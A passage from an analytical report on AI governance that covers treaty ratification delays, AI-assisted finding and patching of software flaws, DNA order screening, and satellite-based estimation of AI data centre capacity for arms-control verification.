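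Events after 1999 support Gallagher, because better evidence removed some of the stated objections without producing the votes. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that verification was better than people generally supposed, and that rivals couldn't gain much from tests too small to detect. The Bush administration continued to oppose the treaty. In 2009 President Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but Nikitin found that he never pressed for a vote and that the next three Congresses held no hearings.

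A broader comparison also suggests that strict inspection doesn't in itself slow ratification. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. New START scored 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Wan and colleagues thought the outliers owed more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. They chose the weights themselves during a two-day research event, so the exact scores matter little, but two of the most intrusive agreements on the list were also among the quickest to enter into force. Strict inspection may even have helped to win over doubtful senators.

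Verification would be easier to challenge for an AI treaty than it was for the nuclear test ban. Senators in 1999 could draw on four decades of research into telling explosions from earthquakes, but nobody has comparable experience with chip monitors. Daley lists questions that a compute threshold would raise, such as how large a hidden training run the system must detect, how to count a run spread over several sites, and when better algorithms will make the threshold obsolete. These are sensible questions, but opponents can also turn any of them into what he calls a "killer amendment", a demand meant to defeat the agreement.

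Suppose that the network monitor catches all 30 disguised runs in the trial described earlier, and a senator then demands proof that it misses fewer than one run in a hundred. If m is the miss rate to be ruled out with 95% confidence, the number of detections needed without a single miss is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m),

which is 29 for a rate of 10% and 299 for 1%. At 30 disguised runs every 60 days, the stricter standard takes 600 days instead of 60. No engineer can say which standard is right, because that depends on how bad one missed run would be and what the country would do without the treaty. The senator may be stalling, or may sincerely believe that a single missed run could be decisive.

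### The AI convention's single ratification

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty commits its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council member states.

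The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the Union isn't a member state. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

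The convention's content does not easily explain this delay. It sends no inspectors, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026, roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep"), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives two explanations. One is ordinary procedure, since ministries must consult each other, check their laws and perhaps draft new ones. The Union could move first because its AI Act already covered most of the requirements. The other is that governments may not want to be bound while their competitors are not, since entry into force would set up a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and gradually build shared expectations.

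Portfolio draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets states show support. States get most of the credit when they sign, so they have little reason to hurry to ratify.

### Procedure or lack of will?

Approval procedures probably don't cause most of the delay, since some countries with easy procedures also ratify slowly. Britain signed the AI convention on its first day and needs only a few weeks of parliamentary time to ratify it, but had not done so two years later. China signed the test ban treaty on its first day in 1996 and still has not ratified it, although its Standing Committee could have approved the treaty at any regular meeting since, and the leadership could almost certainly have secured the votes.

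The American two-thirds rule didn't decide the 1999 vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have failed under a simple majority as well, with 48 in favour and 51 against. The treaty spent nearly all of the three years between signature and rejection waiting for Clinton to submit it or for Helms to schedule it, rather than in legislative work. Similarly, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to ratify, most of them spent waiting for a president who wanted it.

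Ratification did delay New START and the INF Treaty, because both governments wanted the agreements and had to wait for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention falls in between. The Senate was slow, and the treaty itself required a 180-day wait.

Procedure and political will are harder to separate than these cases suggest, because political will can disappear during the procedure. The Biden administration signed the AI convention less than five months before it left office, and Clinton's successor opposed the test ban. An AI agreement that needs ten months of approval is much safer if leaders sign it early in their terms. A procedure that should add only months can end the agreement if an election falls within them.

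### Faster routes and what they cost

An American president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally but rests on the president's own powers or on ordinary legislation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement for their crisis hotline in June 1963, and the line was working by the end of August. An AI incident channel could follow the same route. Limits on training are harder to adopt this way because a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any militarily significant limit on American armaments, and it is unsettled whether AI chips would count as armaments. An agreement based only on the president's powers also gives officials little authority to make private companies open their data centres. Majorities in both houses could grant that authority. In 1972, Congress approved a five-year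 limit on missile launchers about four months after Richard Nixon signed it.

Agreements that a country can join quickly are also easier to leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. But Senate approval is only a weak guarantee against withdrawal, since the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without a Senate vote.

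Political commitments are faster still because they have no legal force, so legislatures may not need to vote on them. They can also be thorough. The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme was a political commitment, and Wan and colleagues gave its verification rules 49 points, just behind the INF Treaty's. Inspectors were checking the new limits within six months. The United States withdrew in 2018, less than three years after the deal.

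Other promises have lasted much longer. Congress and the first President Bush halted American nuclear tests in 1992, and that halt has lasted longer than the 31 years of the ratified INF Treaty. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing worldwide since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. It credits the norm created by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although Moscow, Paris and Washington had stopped testing before that treaty existed. Each country's halt depends on the others continuing theirs. In The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu warns that one country's return to testing could set off reciprocal tests.

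Technical annexes make it easier to change an agreement after ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members update the list of controlled chemicals without returning to their legislatures. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, governments proposed adding that family of chemicals to the list. Members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. An AI treaty could put its compute threshold and approved monitoring devices in such an annex, so engineers could replace an outdated rule in months.

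Legislators who approve an annex of this kind give up part of their say over later changes, and they would probably most want to keep control of the compute threshold. They might accept a narrower power, such as letting officials lower the threshold within a fixed range but requiring a new vote to go beyond it. New START gave the two governments a similarly limited power to extend the treaty once, by up to five years. They did so in early 2021, within two weeks of Joe Biden's inauguration and without a new Senate vote. The treaty did not allow a second extension, and its limits lapsed when the first ran out in February 2026.

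## Which defensive uses of AI need no one else's consent?

Some defences against AI-assisted attacks can be used without waiting for a treaty. A company can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software without asking a rival government, a legislature or even its customers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's risk-targeted tools include many defences of this kind. They can make harm rarer and later while negotiations go on, though they don't help governments reach agreement. In the worked example with 20 potential attackers, defences that stopped four attempts in five delayed the first successful attack from six months to two and a half years.

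### Finding and repairing software flaws

In 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the flaws planted for that round. Teams in the final submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

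DARPA then offered a bonus prize for using the systems on important software. The teams first had to adapt the systems to handle real flaws and write reports that people could easily read. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Google's Big Sleep looks for software flaws, and its first published batch contained 20 in programs such as the video software FFmpeg, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Google's CodeMender also repairs flaws. It scans code, tests whether a suspected flaw is real in an isolated environment, writes a patch and has another model check that the patch breaks nothing else, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026). A developer must approve every change.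 Google DeepMind (2025) said in October that it had contributed 72 of CodeMender's fixes to open-source projects over six months.

### Early access for defenders

The companies with the strongest models have also let selected defenders use them before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had completed the UK institute's simulated attack. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, all of which it fixed. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

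OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives users different levels of access according to their work. In August 2026 OpenAI extended it to more security firms, which can use the models on a customer's behalf but can't hand them over. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists identity checks, agreed limits on testing, and logging among the safeguards. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support that September, and wants defenders to use it within six months.

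Companies can start such programmes, and defenders can apply to them, without anyone else's consent. But the flaws defenders find are often in someone else's software.

### From a finding to an installed patch

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone finds it, someone issues a patch, and the owner of every affected machine installs it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than issuing or installing patches.

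By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period before flaws are published, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also said that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The gap had grown by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic then counted 37,966 findings. Anthropic's public ledger showed that about 5,100 had reached maintainers, who had fixed 217. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a higher company count of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. The fixed share is therefore about 4% or 12%, depending on the count. Garrity's *The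 Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

Many of the findings may not need a patch. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws as serious. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on which flaws matter most, so it has some reason to play down raw totals. But Anthropic agrees that it can't check its findings fast enough, and by October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000.

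Organisations fix their own code much faster than open-source code, where repairs usually depend on volunteers. In three weeks, businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributes this speed largely to their owning the code. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability.

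| Step | Who must act | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Anyone with the code and a capable model | Hours, where people once took months (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Confirm that it matters | Human reviewers and maintainers | About a fifth of Anthropic's candidates reviewed by October 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine) |
| Write and issue a patch | The software's maintainers | 45 minutes in the contest (DARPA), two weeks on average for serious Mythos findings (Anthropic) |
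| Install the patch | Every owner of an affected machine | Median of 43 days (Verizon) |

### Why installing takes longest

The installation figure comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers flaws that the US government lists as known to have been used by attackers. The median time for an organisation to fully fix one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. CyberScoop reports that the patching data cover more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon's data end in November 2025, so they predate the large number of findings from Mythos.

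Defenders were patching more, but their backlog still grew. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion patching records that Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, gave to Verizon. An "instance" is one flaw on one machine. Over four years, the number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. By subtraction, the number closed within 28 days grew about ninefold, while the number left open grew about sixfold.

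Abbasi gives a median of 9 days to close an instance, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. The difference is probably that Verizon counts the time until an organisation has dealt with the flaw everywhere. Suppose an organisation has 20 affected machines, and each one's wait is exponential with a median of 9 days. The chance that it has fixed all 20 by day t is

(1 − 2^(−t/9))²⁰,

which reaches one half after about 44 days. The real waits have a longer tail, since this formula leaves only 12% of instances open after four weeks and Abbasi reports 35%. Still, it shows how an organisation can patch most of its machines quickly and remain exposed for weeks.

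Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. Verizon uses the same records but recommends "refinement, not revolution". Automation would help most with ordinary office computers. A hospital or a water company may run old, customised equipment that a bad update could stop, so it has good reason to test updates first.

These owners are slow to adopt the AI tools as well. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it in 2026. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their human staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. CodeMender was still in preview in November 2026, more than a year after Google announced it, according to Help Net Security's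 *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026). By contrast, criminals took at most two months to start using ARTEX.

### Screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks

Biological defences divide in much the same way. Researchers usually buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Screening software compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, and staff check the customer before filling a suspicious order. A company can start screening orders without anyone else's consent. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised to screen, and the consortium estimates that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

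AI can help an attacker disguise a DNA order and help the screener recognise a sequence that isn't in the database. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that commercial screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After the software's makers updated it, the new versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The update protects people only once the DNA companies install it.

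Suppose that companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and that the software catches 97% of dangerous ones. Someone who picks a company at random has about a 78% chance of being caught, while someone who finds a company that doesn't screen has no chance of being caught. Governments can shrink that gap through their own purchasing. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, although an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it.

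Pathogen surveillance looks for an outbreak that has already begun. Laboratories sequence genetic material from sewage, hospital samples or travellers, and software flags anything unfamiliar or growing unusually fast. A health agency can do this within its own country with the help of local laboratories and sewage works. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing volunteers among arriving air passengers in 2021, and later tested wastewater from aircraft.

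Surveillance is more useful the earlier it detects an outbreak. If infections double every four days, an agency that detects an outbreak 12 days sooner catches it at one-eighth the size. Most of that benefit is lost if the government then spends 12 days deciding what to do. AI may also detect a signal without convincing anyone that it is real, and officials are unlikely to close an airport because a program flagged an unknown sequence in sewage.

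### The gaps that other people leave

A company that patches perfectly can still lose its data through a supplier. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous year. Only 23% of the third-party organisations it studied had fully fixed missing or badly configured extra login checks on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

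This is a milder form of the weakest-link structure. If a hospital's billing company has poor security, attackers may get the billing records, but the hospital's own defences still protect its medical equipment. Each careful owner removes some targets, so a software defence is useful long before everyone adopts it. DNA screening is closer to the strict form because a determined attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

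Repairing a flaw can also expose people who are slow to update, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, as exploit_agent did automatically. Suppose that attackers learn of every flaw from its patch and attack every unpatched machine. If u is the share of machines still unpatched and q is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw without the patch, patching reduces the expected number of machines at risk only if u is smaller than q. On Abbasi's figures, u is 35% after four weeks and 9% in the long run. If attackers had a 20% chance of finding a flaw themselves, patching it would therefore put more machines at risk at first but fewer in the long run. As AI makes attackers better at finding flaws themselves, q rises and the case for patching gets stronger.

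### Tools that also help attackers or alarm rivals

A tool that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for anyone else who uses it, so Google offers the strongest version of CodeMender only to a few governments and trusted partners. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has said it doesn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but OpenAI still reserves its most capable cyber model for approved users. Strict access rules also exclude many defenders, especially small ones without a security team to vouch for them. DNA screening and outbreak monitoring are less open to misuse, although an attacker would be interested in the exact list of sequences the software looks for.

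Rival states may also see defence as a threat, because a government that can shield itself from retaliation has less to fear from attacking first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for this reason. Cyber defence can cause the same suspicion. In November about 30,600 of Anthropic's findings weren't on its public ledger, and the company had said that it would work with the US and allied governments to expand Glasswing. Most of those findings are probably minor, mistaken or unchecked, but Beijing can't verify that or be sure that Washington won't use some of them before the patches come out.

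A patch to an open-source program protects Chinese users as well as American ones, so publishing repairs quickly makes a defence look much less like preparation for an attack. Keeping flaws private to give maintainers time to fix them has the opposite effect.

### How long the head start lasted in 2026

Anthropic argues for restricted release because it expects many companies to offer models as capable as Mythos soon, and it thinks defenders should use the time before then to repair the most important software. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) also expects code to end up harder to attack than ever, after a dangerous transition. This is plausible for software that developers can check before release, but less so for old equipment that nobody updates.

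By the figures above, a serious flaw typically takes about two weeks to patch, and owners take another 43 days to install the patch, for a total of roughly eight weeks. This estimate is crude because it adds an average to a median, and it may be low because the 43 days apply to flaws already known to be under attack, which owners presumably treat as urgent. A head start of less than eight weeks would therefore be too short for most owners, even if the maintainers did everything on time.

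Whether defenders got eight weeks in 2026 depends on what counts as the end of their head start. Google disclosed the criminals' AI-built zero-day exploit five weeks after Glasswing's launch. Google's John Hultquist said the race had "already begun", according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). If the exploit marks the end, the head start lasted at most five weeks, and possibly no time at all, since the criminals must have started before Google caught them. But one exploit doesn't show that they had a model as good as Mythos.

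A later marker is exploit_agent, which Google reported in November. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Google had said two months earlier that its analysts hadn't seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The change therefore came five to seven months after the launch, which would have been enough time for a typical owner to install a patch if the maintainers had issued one. The system attacked flaws that already had patches, so it provides little evidence about whether attackers could match Mythos at finding new ones.

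The flaws Anthropic found have rarely turned up in attacks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published vulnerabilities attributable to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) describes an earlier VulnCheck analysis, which found that in the first half of the year attackers were as likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws as others. The repairs may have come in time, or attackers may not have wanted most of these flaws, as they don't want most flaws of any kind.

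Sceptics doubt that there was much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The finalists in DARPA's contest had already published their systems for anyone to download. But Anthropic cites outside tests in which Mythos was the strongest model at building exploits, which is harder than finding flaws. If both claims are right, the restriction gave defenders extra time against the most sophisticated attacks but little against ordinary ones.

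Defenders cannot control how long their head start lasts, because any company can end it for everyone by releasing a comparable model without safeguards. They have more control over how they use it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the patches installed. It also plans to allow only 30 days before disclosing serious flaws, starting in January 2027. If those days run from the first report and a patch takes two weeks, owners would have 16 days to install it before the details became public.

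## Can independent monitoring replace an agreement between states?

A government can photograph a rival's territory from space without the rival's consent. If satellites and public records could also show what the rival was doing with its AI chips, the two governments might not need inspectors, jointly built equipment or a ratified treaty. Outside analysts can already estimate how much computing power many large data centres hold, but they can learn much less about how it is used.

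### Watching without asking

National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to monitor other countries without entering them. Open-source monitoring uses data that anyone can find or buy, such as commercial satellite images, company statements, chip sales, building permits and power-grid filings.

AI lets analysts search far more of this material. Some software flags changes between older and newer images of an area, and some tracks particular objects over time. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, describes both functions as proven but finds that US intelligence and defence agencies still rely mostly on people to examine images. A state can therefore be slow to adopt even a tool that it can use without another state's cooperation.

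National technical means also depended on the other side's consent more than the name suggests. Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist at the Stimson Center, traced promises not to interfere with them through several treaties, including SALT II (1979) and the INF Treaty (1987). Shortly before New START lapsed in February 2026, the Aerospace Corporation warned in *Noninterference with National Technical Means* that the formal prohibitions on interference would lapse with it.

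### How outsiders found China's missile silos

For decades China had only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, spent years tracking the arsenal using scraps of information in Chinese state media.

In September 2019 the Federation reported a new silo at a missile training area near Jilantai, in northern China. Dome-shaped covers hid the construction, so analysts could look for similar covers elsewhere. Decker Eveleth, a researcher with the James Martin Center, searched commercial satellite images of China's deserts and found many more of them far to the west.

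The Washington Post reported that discovery of more than 100 silos on 30 June 2021. On 26 July Korda and his colleague Hans Kristensen disclosed a second silo field. On 12 August Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, identified a probable third. Korda puts the total at 320 silos, all disclosed within about six weeks.

Missile silos are unusually hard to hide. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across (Morić and Korda 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*), so digging one produces roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. If China's silos are similar, digging 320 of them would produce about 350,000 cubic metres. Silos also tend to be away from cities, and their basic design is nearly 70 years old and much the same everywhere.

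The analysts didn't need Beijing's permission to count the silos, although Morić and Korda think the US government probably knew about many of them already. But the analysts had counted only silos, not missiles, and some commentators in China claimed that the sites were wind farms. The silos also broke no agreement, because China had never accepted a limit on them.

The discovery didn't bring China into arms control either. When New START expired nearly five years later, Beijing said it would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" (AFP, *China shuns calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*, 2026). Washington had wanted China included before anyone found the silos, so the images probably strengthened an existing demand.

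### Seismic stations that needed an invitation

Private monitoring can still depend on a government. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan. The US government was not a party to the agreement, which came 19 months before the two governments agreed on their own joint experiment in December 1987.

The stations stood on Soviet soil, near a nuclear test site. The Americans needed visas, land, and permission to bring in instruments and take recordings home, and Moscow could have ended the project at any time. The agreement came during the Soviet halt in testing, so there were no Soviet explosions to record. The instruments could still measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was one of the facts behind the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Satellites could not have measured this, so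 the scientists had to ask for access.

### Estimating a data centre's size from outside

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts make their estimates:

1. They find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of one county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.
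2. They identify the type of cooling equipment outside the buildings and count the units and their fans.
3. They convert this into IT power, the electricity available to the computers:

   IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

   The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.
4. They infer the type of chip from records of which companies own which chips, then estimate how many the site can run:

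   number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

In the last formula the overhead is about 1.74, so a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 chips that use 1,000 watts each.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* counts seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Its model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. For the whole site, it estimates 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to that of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

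Other clues help to check the result, but each can mislead:

| Clue | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Current IT power | Analysts may mistake the type, and some buildings have no visible fans |
| Backup generators in air-quality permits | Planned peak power | The largest sites increasingly have less backup than their peak |
| Substation | Grid connection | Chinese substations are often inside buildings |
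| Cleared land and finished roofs | Construction dates | Work can pause |
| Chip sales and ownership | Type of chip | The delay between sale and installation is an assumption |

For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

Epoch AI reports a fairly small error. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, but the analysts expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where they had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same figures. In their worst published mistake, they misidentified the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5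 GW, far too much for a building of its size.

An error of a factor of 1.4 would be tolerable for some treaty purposes. In the earlier example, monitors had to account for 72% of the available chip-hours to rule out a hidden run. If outsiders' estimate of the available chip-hours could be too high or too low by that factor, the required share would lie between about 61% and 80%. But satellites can't help monitors account for those chip-hours, because they show roughly how many chips a site can run but not what the chips did.

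### What the images leave out

In satellite images, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The images don't show which model it is training or whether the work is military. AI companies often rent computing power from other firms on secret terms. Even for the Omaha site, which Google owns, Epoch AI marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

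*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem under the INF Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which required access to the missiles. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on all sides would accept.

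Independent monitoring can also miss small sites. Epoch AI warns that data centres under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power without attracting attention. By its formula, a 50 MW site could run about 29,000 1,000-watt chips, enough to finish the hypothetical 20-million-chip-hour run in 29 days. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

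In December 2026 the database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since the analysts concentrate on the largest sites and on facilities that opened in 2024 or later, and their coverage is best in the United States. They have begun to extend it, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China.

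Independent monitoring is likely to work less well in a rival state than in the United States. American local governments publish many permits, and analysts sometimes use drones to film a site or detect its heat. China is unlikely to let foreign analysts fly drones over its data centres, and permits are harder to find in many countries. Beijing can therefore probably learn more about American data centres from public records than Washington can about Chinese ones.

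Because of these gaps, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. Monitoring inside the data centre would fill many of them, but it needs the host's consent.

### Opening silo doors for a satellite

In November 2025, three months before the New START nuclear arms treaty expired, Morić and Korda proposed a middle course. The United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits but check them without inspectors. They would resume exchanging data, avoid interfering with each other's satellites, and make their weapons easier to see from orbit. Morić and Korda call this "cooperative technical means".

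Under this plan, the inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open its door as a satellite passed. Hosts would paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers. AI would search radar images of air bases, count and classify the bombers, and direct sharper cameras to read the codes when the weather allowed. To keep weapons from leaving storage unnoticed, a host could lay metal chains across the access roads. Emergency vehicles could still cross the chains, but any truck would move them enough for a radar satellite to detect.

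Warheads are harder to count. A country could uncover the front of a missile so that satellites could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, or both sides could assign each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Morić and Korda concede that satellite images could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, and that satellites could miss the movement of a few weapons. They also say it is unknown whether commercial images can reliably show that an open silo holds a missile, though government satellites probably can.

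Critics raised the main objection before the proposal existed. Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, argued that it was impossible to count the warheads on deployed Russian missiles without inspections. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* argued more mildly that states could use national technical means to count missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but that confidence about warheads would fall over time.

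The proposal partly addresses this, because the number of exposed re-entry vehicles is an upper bound on the number of warheads. Schneider's evidence also counts against inspections, since he quotes Senator Christopher Bond, who said in 2010 that the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit in New START, a treaty that included inspections. Someone who applied Bond's standard would probably reject both the proposal and inspections.

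A bigger problem for the proposal is that both governments have to cooperate. Morić and Korda suggest an informal arrangement, which would avoid ratification, but each side would still have to open its silos when asked. Hours after New START expired, a reporter asked the White House whether the two countries had agreed to keep observing its terms, and the spokesperson replied "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*).

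Relations may have improved since. Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen that November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This is a much smaller step than opening missile silos to inspection.

### What satellites can replace

States have used satellites in place of inspectors before. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but Washington and Moscow observed its limits until 1986 and checked each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, but nearly two years later the US government could still say "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the treaty's limits.

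In both cases the two governments had already negotiated the numbers. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) describes verification between states as judging whether a country's behaviour is consistent with restrictions that both have accepted. Without such restrictions, an observer can report a large data centre but can't call it a violation.

Independent monitoring is still useful without an agreement, especially for warning. Epoch AI says the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an analyst who spots the cleared land may give a rival a year or more of notice that new capacity is coming. Watching construction would not show when a particular training run began, which Daley's declaration rule is meant to establish.

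Published images can also embarrass a government that denies what it is building, and a state can share them without revealing what its own satellites can see. By contrast, when Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch in 2019, outside analysts worked out from it that American spy satellites could see details of 10 centimetres or smaller. If talks begin later, negotiators can start from independent estimates rather than figures supplied by either side.

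Independent monitors can't see a data centre's records. Daley notes that data centres themselves are visible, but that it takes an agreement to compel their operators to produce logs. A state that holds back while others monitor it also gets nothing in return, because the observers haven't promised to hold back too.

Disputes about the evidence are also hard to settle from outside. Suppose a government says it will tolerate at most 500 MW of IT power at a rival's site, and analysts estimate that a site has 600 MW. If their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4, there is about a one-in-four chance that the site is really below 500 MW. The estimate would have to reach about 770 MW to reduce that chance to 5%. The rival could settle the matter by letting inspectors in, but without an agreement it has no obligation to.

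The accused government also has to believe the analysts. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that a competing model from the company SemiAnalysis is private and for sale. Baker and colleagues note that secret intelligence is even harder for third parties to check. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt an American estimate of a Chinese site, and vice versa.

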